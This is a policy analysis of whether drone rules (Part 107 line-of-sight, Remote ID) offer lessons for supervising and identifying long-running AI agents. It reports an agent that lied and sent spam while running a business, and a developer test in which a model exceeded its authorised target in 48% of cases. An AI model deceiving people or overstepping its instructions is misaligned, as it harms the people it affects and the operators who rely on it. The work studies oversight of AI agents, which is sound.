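# Limits on unsupervised operation as a control on the misuse of AI agents: evidence from drone regulation

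## What counts as unsupervised operation, for a drone and for an AI agent?

Limits on unsupervised operation allow a machine to work only while a person watches it, stands ready to stop it, or is named as the person responsible for it. Small drones in the United States have flown under such limits since 2016. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer, now sometimes work for hours or days with nobody watching. Lawmakers could place similar duties on the people who run them, partly to reduce misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a drone or an agent to do harm or break the law. The drone rules have a record of several years to examine, but the oldest of them exists mainly to prevent collisions, not crime.

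### The drone rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, issued its rules for drones under 55 pounds, known as Part 107, in June 2016. Their best-known limit is visual line of sight, which means the pilot or a designated visual observer must be able to see the drone unaided throughout the flight. A visual observer watches the drone and the sky around it in order to warn the pilot. Hobbyists can fly under a separate exception, but they too must keep the aircraft in sight, according to *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023), a report from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The requirement therefore applies to many people, since the FAA put the national fleet in 2021 at about 1.58 million recreational drones and 622,000 commercial ones.

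A drone flight is "beyond visual line of sight", or BVLOS, when the pilot cannot see the drone, even if the pilot is steering it through its camera the whole time. A drone that follows a programmed route a hundred yards away while its pilot only watches is within line of sight. The line-of-sight rule therefore forbids the first flight and allows the second, even though only the first pilot is steering.

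An operator who wants to fly farther needs a waiver, which is the FAA's permission for one operator to depart from a rule on stated conditions. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi describe how the line-of-sight requirement hampered drone flights over long stretches of flooded highway after Hurricane Helene struck North Carolina in 2024. In August 2025, the FAA published proposed rules, called Part 108, that would allow routine BVLOS flight without individual waivers. The agency sent a draft rule to White House reviewers in July 2026.

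Since 2023 most drones must also carry Remote ID, which broadcasts by radio the drone's identifier, its position, and the position of its operator or take-off point. The FAA likens it to a "digital license plate", and like a plate number, the identifier can be linked to a name only through a registration record. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), Remote ID should help police and others locate people who fly unsafely or where flight is prohibited. Remote ID was therefore meant partly to catch offenders, which is much less true of the line-of-sight rule.

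### Agents that work for hours or days

An AI agent uses a tool to run a command, open a web page or send a message, takes in the result, and goes on to another step, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. A long-horizon agent pursues a goal through many such actions over hours or days, with little or no human input.

The software developer Dan Holloran describes an ordinary example in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026). Five times a day, a small computer at Holloran's home starts a session of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent sorts through reported problems in eight software projects, repairs failed tests and builds features that Holloran asked for the night before. It then submits its changes, and Holloran reviews and accepts them.

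The figure most widely cited for how long AI agents can work alone measures the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this figure, called a "time horizon", for many leading models. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the experts' time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that this is not a measure of how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a day may take an agent only an hour or two.

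With that caution, the length of the tasks that AI models can finish is growing quickly. In May 2026 METR regarded its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because it had too few long tasks. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result, which is that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate held for a year, the length would grow about tenfold. The same models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgment rather than a checkable answer.

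In practice, most users' agents run for shorter periods. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using Claude Code usage records gathered by mid-2026, found that sessions were very short on average and that only the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. The policy question concerns these rare long runs, which can now last for days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day run in which the company's model Claude, working "largely autonomously", wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate results on the way. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, said that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased mode in which its coding agent Codex would set itself follow-up tasks and keep going until a user put it "to sleep".

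Long runs also fail often. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed 75% of one class of complex coding tasks. These failures give a business reason to keep a person nearby, but they may matter less to someone with harmful aims, who can restart a failed run provided the failure has not alerted anyone.

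### What "unsupervised" means in each case

Under Part 107, a drone flight is unsupervised if nobody can see the aircraft. An AI agent has no physical position, so the nearest equivalent to its distance from an observer is the share of its work that gets a person's attention. A useful measure of this share is the supervision ratio, the hours of human attention required per hour of agent work. For drones, the line-of-sight rule requires a ratio of at least one, because somebody must watch each aircraft for the whole flight.

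For heavy users of agents, the ratio of supervision time to agent time is far below one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of Codex users among the company's staff regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day by running many agents in parallel. A person who spent an eight-hour day only watching those agents could give each agent-hour at most eight minutes, a ratio of about 0.13. Requiring a ratio of one would prevent people from working this way.

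The timing of human attention matters as much as its amount. Holloran's agents run unattended, but their changes to the projects take effect only after Holloran approves them. Reviewing a drone flight afterwards is too late to prevent a collision. Agents that send emails or spend money are like drones in this respect, unlike agents that only draft things. It therefore seems best to call an agent unsupervised when no person watches it, approves its actions or stands ready to stop them before they take effect. A supervision requirement is a duty to have a person do at least one of these things.

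An identification requirement is a different duty, closer to Remote ID for drones. It would require an agent to present a credential that others can trace to a responsible person or organisation, but the agent could comply while running unsupervised for a week.

Either duty would depend heavily on where the model runs. Most people reach a leading model through a provider, the company that runs the model behind an agent and can see or cut off its use. Providers often see only part of that use. Anthropic can link requests across whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but when it studies traffic from other developers' software, it can only analyse actions in isolation. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it without a provider.

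### Misuse, carelessness and agents that overstep

People who worry about unsupervised machines often have three different problems in mind, and a rule that helps a lot with one may not help with another at all.

Deliberate misuse involves a person who knows what they are doing, such as a smuggler who flies contraband over a wall or a thief who sets an agent to break into company networks. Careless or uninformed use includes the hobbyist who has never heard of the restricted airspace around a stadium, and the office worker who gives an agent the password to everything because it is quicker. In the third problem, the person has lawful aims and gives reasonable instructions, but the system goes beyond them.

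Records of drone violations rarely distinguish pilots who meant harm from those who only wanted, for example, a picture of a game. Pearl and Badgi cite a National Football League count of more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, against about a dozen in 2017. The line-of-sight rule was in force throughout. The count is weak evidence about misuse in either direction, because it does not separate the two groups of pilots and some of the rise may come from more drones and better detection.

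Agents blur the categories too. Bottleneck Labs reports in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* that it gave an agent a phone app to manage, a bank account, a computer with full access and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours the agent made 1,129 tool calls, some of which made legitimate improvements to the software. By the company's own account, the agent also lied and sent spam. No one involved wanted that, so it was not misuse. Given the instruction's wording, it is arguable whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the instructions were careless.

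Better training can make agents less likely to overstep their instructions without reducing misuse. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its released version, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a single test by the developer. Even if the improvement holds everywhere, an agent that stays within its instructions is safer for honest users but may also be more useful to dishonest ones, unless it also declines harmful work.

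Supervision, similarly, works better against mistakes than against crimes by the agent's owner. A person who watches an agent to stop mistakes may stop some. When the owner is the offender, the supervisor is the owner or someone working for the owner, as when a drone smuggler's visual observer looks out for police. That supervisor will step in only if the crime is going badly.

### Five ways a rule can reduce misuse

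Such rules could still work, because a rule can hinder an offender who does not cooperate. It might do so in five ways.

1. It can make the act impossible. Drone software can block take-off near an airport, and a provider can close an account. Words in a regulation do not achieve this alone. Somebody has to build the limit into the machine or the service, and it will not bind a person who assembles a drone from parts or downloads an open-weight model.

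2. It can make the act dearer, in money, time or skill. The offender might have to stand closer to the target, or buy hardware to run a model privately. Lawful users usually pay as well, so a rule of this sort earns its keep only if it costs offenders more than it costs everyone else, or if the harm it prevents is very large.

3. It can deter, through the risk of being caught. This needs an offender who believes the risk is real, and who is within reach of a court.

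4. It can help someone detect the misuse while it is happening. Detection is worth little unless the person who detects can also act. Pearl and Badgi point out that only a few federal agencies had legal authority to jam, intercept or disable a rogue drone until Congress extended it in the defence legislation for 2026.

5. It can help investigators trace the offender afterwards, by leaving a record that connects the act to a person. The record has to be true, and an offender has every reason to make it false.

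Simple algebra shows how several of these fit together. Suppose an offender expects to gain G from the act, must spend c to carry it out, and has a chance p of being caught and receiving a penalty F. A calculating offender goes ahead when G is greater than c + pF. Making the act more expensive raises c, and better detection and tracing raise p. Because F is multiplied by p, a severe penalty deters little if hardly anyone is caught. A new duty to supervise or identify also creates a new offence, but the fine for flying out of sight adds almost nothing to F for someone who already risks prison for smuggling, so most of the effect has to come through c and p. Real offenders are often less calculating, and some care very little about F.

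Smuggling and computer intrusion are already crimes, and people who commit them have shown that they are willing to break the law. The central question is therefore whether a duty that lawful users obey changes what offenders do.

The duty could still affect offenders in at least two indirect ways. Offenders buy much of their equipment from the same shops as everyone else, so if manufacturers and providers build the duty into their products, an offender gets it by default and has to work to remove it. Widespread compliance also makes violations easier to spot. If nearly every lawful drone broadcasts an identifier, a drone that doesn't will attract attention. This second effect requires very high compliance among honest users and someone equipped to notice the exceptions. Without both, the duty falls on honest users rather than offenders.

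## What does the line-of-sight rule require, and does it stop misuse?

The line-of-sight rule is the drone duty closest to a supervision requirement, and most pilots whose flights researchers have recorded seem to follow it or come close. Obeying the rule would have prevented a 2025 collision between a drone and a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. But a smuggler can obey it and still fly a drone over a prison fence, because the drone can stay in plain view all the way.

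### The three sections of the rule

The rule takes up three short sections of the regulations, which appear in full in eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the government's online edition. Section 107.31 contains the main duty. The remote pilot in command (who is legally responsible for the flight), the person at the controls if that is someone else, and any visual observer must all be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. A view through binoculars or the drone's own camera does not count.

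The pilot, the person at the controls and any observer must all be able to see the drone, but they need not all watch it. Either the pilot and the person at the controls watch it, or the observer does. A racing pilot may therefore wear goggles that show the camera's view while an observer watches the drone. According to *Section 107.31 Visual line of sight aircraft operation*, a guide by the law firm Rupprecht Law, such a pilot should be able to pull off the goggles and find the drone quickly. A pilot also cannot fly farther by posting observers along the route, because the pilot must be able to see the drone too.

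Section 107.31 also lists the purposes of watching the drone. The people on the ground must know where it is, judge its height, direction and tilt, look out for other air traffic and hazards, and make sure that it does not endanger anyone's life or property. When a flight has an observer, section 107.33 also requires the pilot and observer to stay in effective communication at all times and to work together to scan the airspace for anything the drone might hit.

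Section 107.35 forbids anyone to fly, command or observe more than one drone at a time. Without it, one person could lawfully watch ten drones at once, provided all ten stayed in view. Section 107.35 therefore keeps the supervision ratio at one or more people per drone. A law on AI agents could require that a person be able to watch each agent without requiring a different person for each.

### A rule against collisions

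The FAA's 2016 explanation of the line-of-sight rule, which Rupprecht Law reprints, starts from the much older duty of every aircraft operator to stay vigilant during flight, in order to see and avoid other aircraft. A cockpit pilot does this by looking out of the window. A drone pilot is on the ground, so the nearest equivalent is watching the drone and the sky around it.

A drone pilot cannot rely on the crew of another aircraft to avoid a collision, because drones are very hard to see from the air. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by university researchers for the FAA, cites flight tests in which pilots spotted a stationary drone only 13.6% of the time. The FAA's advice to drone pilots, *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, gives top priority to seeing and avoiding other aircraft, especially helicopters, and to not endangering people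 or property on the ground.

The FAA's plans for flights beyond line of sight also suggest that the line-of-sight rule is meant to prevent collisions. According to GAO, the rules proposed in August 2025 would require drones on such flights to detect and avoid other aircraft. That requirement is a sensible substitute for a pilot watching for collisions, but it would make little sense as a safeguard against smuggling.

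Section 107.31 doesn't address what a drone carries or films. The duty not to endanger life or property covers some crimes, such as using a drone as a weapon, but a pilot attacking a target usually benefits from being able to see it. Any effect the rule has on misuse is therefore incidental.

The rule could still help limit misuse as a by-product. To see a small drone, a pilot must stand within a few hundred yards of it, so a police officer who notices the drone has some chance of finding the pilot on foot. Part 107 also requires certificated pilots to show their certificate and identification to any law enforcement officer who asks. The rule might therefore raise p, the offender's chance of being caught, provided that the offender obeys it.

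### How far people fly

The rule sets no maximum distance, since the limit depends on the drone, the light and the pilot's eyes. A person with normal eyesight can make out detail that spans about a sixtieth of a degree. A drone one foot across, typical of small hobby models, spans that angle at about 3,400 feet, where it is at best a dot. To judge which way it is tilted, the pilot has to make out parts several times smaller, so the practical limit is probably nearer 1,000 feet. Lights or a larger aircraft would extend it.

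ASSURE measured how far drones fly from their operators. It placed seven Remote ID receivers at five locations, four in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach, Florida, and used broadcasts collected from November 2023 to November 2024 to calculate the distance between each drone and its operator. Across 6,037 flights, the median maximum distance was 619 feet. A small number of long flights raised the mean to 1,482 feet. In 79% of flights, the drone stayed within three tenths of a nautical mile of its operator, and in 3% (180 flights) it went more than one nautical mile away.

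The study tested compliance with several parts of Part 107, such as the limits on height and speed, but not with line of sight. Its data could not show which pilots had waivers, so the distances flown allow only a rough estimate of violations. About 3% of the flights went more than a nautical mile from the pilot, where a small drone is almost certainly out of sight, so they probably went farther than a pilot without a waiver may fly. Another 18% or so went between 0.3 and one nautical mile, and many of those pilots could not have judged which way a small drone was tilted. The share of flights that broke the rule at some point could therefore be well above 3%.

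Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) tried to measure compliance directly in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operator Compliance with Visual Line of Sight Requirements*. They used a detection device made by the drone company DJI to record 30 days of flights at one location in the southern United States. Only 110 of the 1,013 recorded flights had usable distances. The researchers compared these distances with a model of how far away a person could see that type of drone, and found that 5.5% of the flights, or about six, went beyond the limit. With so few flights, the percentage is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

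A83, the successor to the 2025 study, found drones even closer to their operators. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes A83's first annual report, in which 58.2% of position data came from drones within a tenth of a nautical mile of the operator, and 92.6% of operations took place within half a nautical mile. The earlier study's figure for position data within a tenth of a mile was 44.9%. The gap may reflect different locations rather than a change in behaviour. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the project's official summary, describes the findings as preliminary.

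### Obedience or convenience

Most pilots might keep their drones this close even without the rule. The drones in these studies are mostly small camera models. In the A83 data, nearly half of the position reports came from drones that were not moving, and in the earlier study 38% of flights lasted less than five minutes. Someone filming a roof or a soccer game has little reason to send the drone a mile away. Neither study has a comparison group of similar pilots who were free to fly out of sight.

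The height data show a limit affecting behaviour. Part 107 generally caps flights at 400 feet above the ground. ASSURE found that 1,441 flights reached their highest point between 350 and 400 feet, compared with 410 between 400 and 450 feet. This concentration just below the cap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The flights that went higher generally stayed below about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in an app from DJI, which made 86% of the drones that the researchers identified. Distances from the operator show no similar concentration, and the number of flights just declines as distance increases.

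A pile-up can form only at a limit that is a specific number. Software can enforce such a limit, but it can't enforce a requirement that the pilot be able to see the drone. Similarly, a provider could build a cap on running time or spending into an AI agent, but a duty to "keep an eye on" the agent would depend on the user's conscientiousness.

Pilots do not always obey even a limit set as a definite number. More than a fifth of the flights went above 400 feet at some point. Some of those may have been lawful, for instance if the drone was close to a tall building, but many probably were not. Their pilots broke the height limit while broadcasting their own position, which suggests carelessness or ignorance rather than an attempt to hide.

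### The pilots that the sensors miss

The distance studies have a more serious limitation as evidence about misuse. A Remote ID receiver detects only drones that broadcast Remote ID, which ASSURE lists among its study's limitations. A person planning a crime has an obvious reason to fly a drone that doesn't.

Suppose that 1,000 flights cross an area in a month, and 50 of them carry contraband. The smugglers have all disabled their Remote ID broadcasts, and half of the other pilots broadcast, roughly the share of commercial registrations that listed Remote ID in April 2025. The receiver records 475 flights, none of them by smugglers. If smuggling flights quadruple to 200 of the 1,000, the number of recorded flights falls to 400, and still none are by smugglers.

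The receiver's limited range causes a second problem. Two thirds of the messages in the study came from drones within a mile of the receiver, and buildings or terrain can block the signal. If a drone flies out of range, the receiver stops recording it, so the longest flights may look shorter than they were.

Some flights do look suspicious. In Terre Haute, Indiana, the researchers recorded a drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail. They called the flight "suspect" but cautioned that flights near such places are not necessarily illegal, and nothing in their account suggests a delivery. The pilot could have been a smuggler or just someone curious.

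The data therefore describe fairly well how far ordinary pilots fly, but they are nearly useless for measuring how many people deliberately break the rule. Providers' usage records for AI agents have a similar gap for open-weight models.

### A careless flight over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, while a wildfire burned in Pacific Palisades, a game developer named Peter Akemann parked on the top floor of a garage in nearby Santa Monica and launched a drone to look at the fire damage. *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025) reports that he flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane on loan from Quebec with two crew members aboard. It made a hole about three by six inches in the left wing, and mechanics took the plane out of service during the fire. Repairs cost at least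 $65,169.

The distance, about 1.35 nautical miles, would have put this flight among the longest 3% in the ASSURE study. Obeying the line-of-sight rule would almost certainly have prevented this collision, because the drone would have stayed in Santa Monica. The FAA had also temporarily banned drones near the fires, and obeying that ban would have prevented the collision regardless of how far the drone was from its pilot.

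Akemann also had good reason to obey. KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports that the authorities saw no sign that he meant to hit the plane. He stood to gain only a look at the damage. He was sentenced to 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025). If the look was worth $100, a 1 in 1,500 chance of having to pay $156,000 should have deterred anyone who weighed the risk against the gain, even ignoring prison.

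This suggests that Akemann wasn't calculating. People who launch a drone to see a fire probably don't picture a collision, and without one they can expect no consequences. Akemann was charged with unsafe operation of a drone, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, and most of the money he had to pay was compensation for the damage. A prosecution would have been much less likely if the drone had missed the plane and returned. The U.S. Attorney's Office credited the FBI with the investigation but did not explain how the FBI identified the pilot.

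A limit in the drone's software might work better on careless pilots, because it applies whether or not they know the rules. DJI used to block its drones from flying in some areas. According to ASSURE, the company changed its US system on January 13, four days after the collision, to show warnings instead, leaving compliance to the pilot. A warning would help a pilot who did not know about a flight ban more than one who knew and flew anyway.

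Staying close to the drone does not guarantee safety either, because it allows someone to watch the sky for other aircraft but does not ensure that anyone does. ASSURE describes a 2021 collision near Toronto in which a small Cessna coming in to land hit a police drone. The drone had been hovering at 400 feet for more than two minutes while officers near its pilot followed the operation on a screen.

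### Deliveries to prisons

Smugglers use drones to carry drugs, phones and other contraband over prison fences. A smuggler could park on a public road 600 feet from the yard, about the median distance in the ASSURE data, and fly a single drone, keeping it in sight the whole time. This would satisfy sections 107.31 and 107.35. The drop may also comply with Part 107's rule on dropping objects, which forbids only drops that create an undue hazard to people or property. The flight would break other laws, but obeying the line-of-sight rule would not prevent the delivery.

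Obeying the line-of-sight rule would make a smuggler easier to find. A pilot who must stay within 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) of the yard has to be inside a fairly small circle. If the pilot can instead operate from 2,500 metres away, as Akemann did, the circle is about 20 times larger, because area grows with the square of the distance. At night, a pilot obeying the rule would also need lights on a small drone to see it, and guards could see those lights too.

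These are reasons for a smuggler to disobey, and the violation is nearly impossible to notice. A guard who sees a drone over the yard cannot tell whether its pilot can see it, so widespread compliance does not make violations stand out the way it usually does. Smugglers can therefore choose how far away to stand. Distance makes them harder to catch, but it also makes it harder to drop a package in the right place, so some will stay within sight of the drone for convenience, and the rule does not change their behavior either.

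The other indirect way the rule could limit misuse, by changing the products that offenders buy, has not worked here. Part 107 requires pilots to keep the drone in sight but leaves its range to the manufacturer. Akemann's flight shows that a hobbyist's drone can fly far beyond where its pilot can see it, so a smuggler can break the rule without modifying the drone.

Official counts of drone deliveries to prisons could show how large the problem is, but not, on their own, whether the rule reduces it. The rule has applied throughout the country since 2016, so there are no similar prisons without it to use as a comparison. Drones have also become more common since then, which could push the count up even if the rule deterred some people. A better test would be to find out where convicted smugglers stood when they flew. If most were within sight of their drones, the rule would be largely irrelevant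 to the crime, and if most were far out of sight, they were ignoring the rule.

According to AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, an account from the US Air Force's investigators, a man named Zhou photographed Vandenberg Space Force Base in California from a drone he flew over it. The investigators found that he had searched online for the rules on flying there and had exchanged messages about hacking drone software to get around height limits. He pleaded guilty to violating the airspace and received four months in jail. The case involved photography rather than smuggling, and the account does not establish what Zhou meant to do with the pictures. Still, the case suggests that knowing the rules does not stop some people, and that software limits mainly hold back those who don't look for a way around them.

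The line-of-sight rule has a side effect that might make it useful against crime: it brings the pilot close to the scene. A duty to supervise AI agents would not have this effect, because a person can supervise an agent from another country as easily as from the next room. An offender who obeyed the duty would have to spend time supervising, but would be no easier for the police to find.

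## Does Remote ID lead police to people who misuse drones?

Remote ID can lead police to a pilot whose drone is broadcasting, which makes it useful against careless pilots. People planning crimes can fly drones that don't broadcast, and so many lawful drones currently don't broadcast either that a missing signal is very weak evidence of misuse.

### From the drone to the front door

A drone that complies with the Remote ID rule broadcasts a short radio message, usually by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, at least once a second from take-off to shutdown. The final rule from the FAA (2021) requires the message to give the drone's identifier, position, altitude and speed, the position of the pilot's controls, the time, and whether there is an emergency. Manufacturers build this broadcast into most new drones. The owner of an older drone can attach a small transmitter, called a broadcast module, which gives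 the take-off point instead of the pilot's position, so a pilot who walks away after launching is harder to find.

Somebody then has to pick up the message with a suitable smartphone or a dedicated receiver, but the signal is weak. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers for ASSURE's 2025 study, estimates a range of about three nautical miles in cities and suburbs and seven in the countryside. Most of the messages in that study came from within a mile.

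A police officer can use a Remote ID message in two ways. The quicker is to go straight to the pilot's position, which a drone with built-in Remote ID must report accurately to within 100 feet. Most pilots stay within a few hundred yards of their drones, so an officer standing under the drone could often reach the pilot on foot in two or three minutes, without knowing the pilot's name. But the officer has to be nearby already, with a phone or receiver running, and may have little time, since nearly 90% of the flights that ASSURE timed lasted less than 35 minutes.

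The slower way is to look up the drone's identifier, normally a serial number, in the FAA's registry to find the owner's name. An officer can then visit the owner, perhaps days later. But the owner may have lent or sold the drone, so police still need evidence of who was flying it.

### Why there is no central record

In December 2019, the FAA proposed that most drones both broadcast their information locally and send it over the internet to private companies, which would collect it and pass it on. It received about 53,000 comments, many from recreational flyers. The FAA dropped the internet requirement from the final rule, citing public opposition and technical problems it had not foreseen. A broadcast also works without an internet connection and costs less.

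The change made past flights much harder to investigate. With the internet version, a detective could have looked up on Monday which drones had flown near a prison on Saturday night. With a broadcast, the detective can find out only if a receiver was in range at the time and somebody saved the data. ASSURE lists the lack of a consolidated network of receivers among the main obstacles to holding pilots accountable.

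Such a network would need at least eight receivers to cover a city of 300 square miles if each covered a radius of three nautical miles, and at least 95 if each covered a radius of one mile. A receiver may also detect no drones in an area because the area is out of range. ASSURE's receiver in Daytona Beach, Florida, detected none near a local prison, and the researchers thought the prison was probably too far away.

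### The registry lookup

When GAO audited Remote ID in June 2024, police could not search the registry directly. They sent the drone's identifier to one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents, who checked whether the drone was registered and sent back information about the owner. In January 2024 the FAA had 25 of these agents for the whole country, and they also did other work, such as helping to investigate drug smuggling by air. FAA officials told GAO that the agents typically replied within 48 hours.

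All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this process would significantly delay a response. The FAA was giving about 6,000 more of its own staff access to the registry, but this would still not provide answers in real time. Many police forces also knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. One large metropolitan department had expected direct access to the registry once the rule took effect, but did not get it. GAO's sample was small and not representative, but the 48-hour figure came from the FAA.

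The lookup has since improved. According to GAO's later updates, by January 2026 the FAA had built a search tool called DiSCVR, which other agencies can connect to their own systems. The FAA says an authorised officer can search by serial number, registration number or position information from the broadcast and get any matching records. The tool also searches approvals for flights near airports. DroneDJ's *Rogue drone pilots face new FAA tracking system* (2026) puts the time from spotting a drone to identifying its operator at minutes, but this is what the tool makes possible, not a measured average.

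Access is still uneven. Police apply through fusion centers, which are regional offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* reports that the tool was active at 25 of the 78 centers through which the government plans to offer it. The FAA limits it to law enforcement because the records contain personal information, some of it about young people. FAA officials told GAO that the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and had no direct access to the data. The Department of Homeland Security also expected to finish a Remote ID app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

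In April, the FAA (2026) also announced a programme to resolve certain minor drone violations more quickly. This could raise p, the chance of being caught and penalised, for a pilot tempted to film a game, though it is unlikely to matter much to a smuggler.

### Who broadcasts

In April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) listed Remote ID equipment, as did 31% of recreational registrations (139,166 of 456,169). ASSURE obtained these counts from the FAA.

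These are shares of registrations, and the share of flights could be quite different. Many registrations probably belong to old drones that sit in closets, which would make the share of flights that broadcast higher. But the count leaves out unregistered drones, whose owners may be less likely to comply with Remote ID. One recreational registration can also cover several drones. To measure the share of flights, researchers would have to put a Remote ID receiver next to a sensor, such as a radar or camera, that can detect drones that don't broadcast.

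Some drones can lawfully fly without broadcasting Remote ID. A drone that weighs 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less doesn't need it if its owner flies it purely for recreation. Heavier drones can fly without it inside an "FAA-recognized identification area", such as a model-aircraft club's field. Only clubs that the FAA recognises and educational institutions can apply for one of these areas, and the pilot must stay inside it and keep the drone in sight. The exemption for these areas mainly helps people with home-built or older aircraft. It hinders the police relatively little, since they know where the field is and which club or school to ask.

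The rule had also been in full force for only 13 months at the time of the April 2025 counts, so adoption may have risen since. Pilots were supposed to comply by September 16, 2023, but the FAA said it might not penalise violations before March 16, 2024, because broadcast modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for exempt areas.

### One manufacturer's choices

Most owners who comply with Remote ID only have to avoid disabling a broadcast that the manufacturer was required to build in. About 81% of the commercial registrations with Remote ID, and 76% of the recreational ones, were for drones with this built-in broadcast.

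Unmanned Airspace reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in ASSURE's newer study, A83, compared with 86% in the earlier one. Both figures cover only drones that broadcast, and ASSURE suspected that the earlier one overstated DJI's share because the company adopted built-in Remote ID early. Even so, DJI's design decisions determine what a very large number of American drones do by default.

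These defaults are the rule's most promising way to help police find offenders, especially those who act on impulse, such as someone who uses an ordinary new drone to spy on a neighbour. A smuggler who makes deliveries every week has more reason to plan ahead and more time to learn how to avoid being identified.

A disadvantage of relying on a manufacturer is that it can reverse any policy the law doesn't require. In January 2025, DJI replaced its flight blocks with warnings, and ASSURE predicted that this would lead to more flights into airports, prisons and other protected places.

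A little evidence bears on this prediction. The FAA publishes maps of the maximum heights at which it may approve drone flights near airports without further safety analysis. In ASSURE's earlier data, all from before DJI's change, 478 of 1,120 flights near three airports (43%) went above those heights. In A83's first annual report, for 2025, 58% of operations did. The second figure is higher, as ASSURE predicted, but some of the pilots may have had special permission. The two studies also covered different places and may have counted differently, so it would be a mistake to attribute much of the difference to DJI.

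### What a missing signal is worth

Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might let the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. How well that works depends on how many lawful drones don't broadcast Remote ID.

Suppose that one flight in 1,000 is hostile and that its pilot has silenced the drone. If half of the 999 lawful flights are also silent, there are about 500 silent lawful flights and one silent hostile flight. A silent drone then has about a 1 in 500 chance, or 0.2%, of being hostile. In general, if h is the share of flights that are hostile and s is the share of lawful flights that are silent, the chance is h / (h + (1 − h)s).

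| Lawful flights that broadcast | Silent lawful flights, out of 999 | Chance that a silent drone is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | about 100 | 1% |
| 99% | about 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 50% |

Most of the benefit of Remote ID comes only when compliance is nearly complete. Going from 50% to 90% compliance would be a big achievement for the FAA, but police who investigated every drone that wasn't broadcasting Remote ID would still find about 100 innocent pilots for each hostile one. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that a licence plate system would have negligible value if only 90% of cars displayed plates. The document, also known as RFC 9153, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

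The exemptions may make the results at the top of the table unattainable. If 5% of lawful flights were exempt, only about 2% of flights without a Remote ID signal would be hostile, even if everyone else complied. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents that present no credential.

The figure of one hostile flight in 1,000 is invented, and in some places the true share must be far higher. Perhaps one flight in ten over a prison yard at 2 a.m. is a delivery. A drone that isn't broadcasting would then have an 18% chance of being hostile at 50% compliance and a 92% chance at 99%. But guards who see any drone over the yard at that hour will investigate it anyway. A missing signal would be most useful where there is a lot of ordinary drone traffic, but it also requires the highest compliance there.

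Police also need a way to detect a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID. A Remote ID receiver cannot do this, and drones are often hard to detect by radar because they are small, slow and close to the ground. If a building blocks a lawful drone's signal, that drone will also seem not to be broadcasting.

### A signal that may be false

A drone that broadcasts Remote ID may still be unlawful. The drone or its operator supplies the broadcast information, so, as Card and colleagues point out, it may be wrong by accident or on purpose. They write that under the technical standard most Remote ID systems follow, even the drone's identifier "can be merely an unsubstantiated claim".

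The usual remedy on the internet is a digital signature. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. This is harder for a drone because the standard requires drones that use Bluetooth to send very short messages that older phones can receive, which leaves little room for a signature. The phone also cannot send queries to the drone, and either device may be offline. The IETF group requires that an observer be able to verify the information both with and without an internet connection, and that the information be reliable enough to justify immediate action, such as triggering a defence against the drone.

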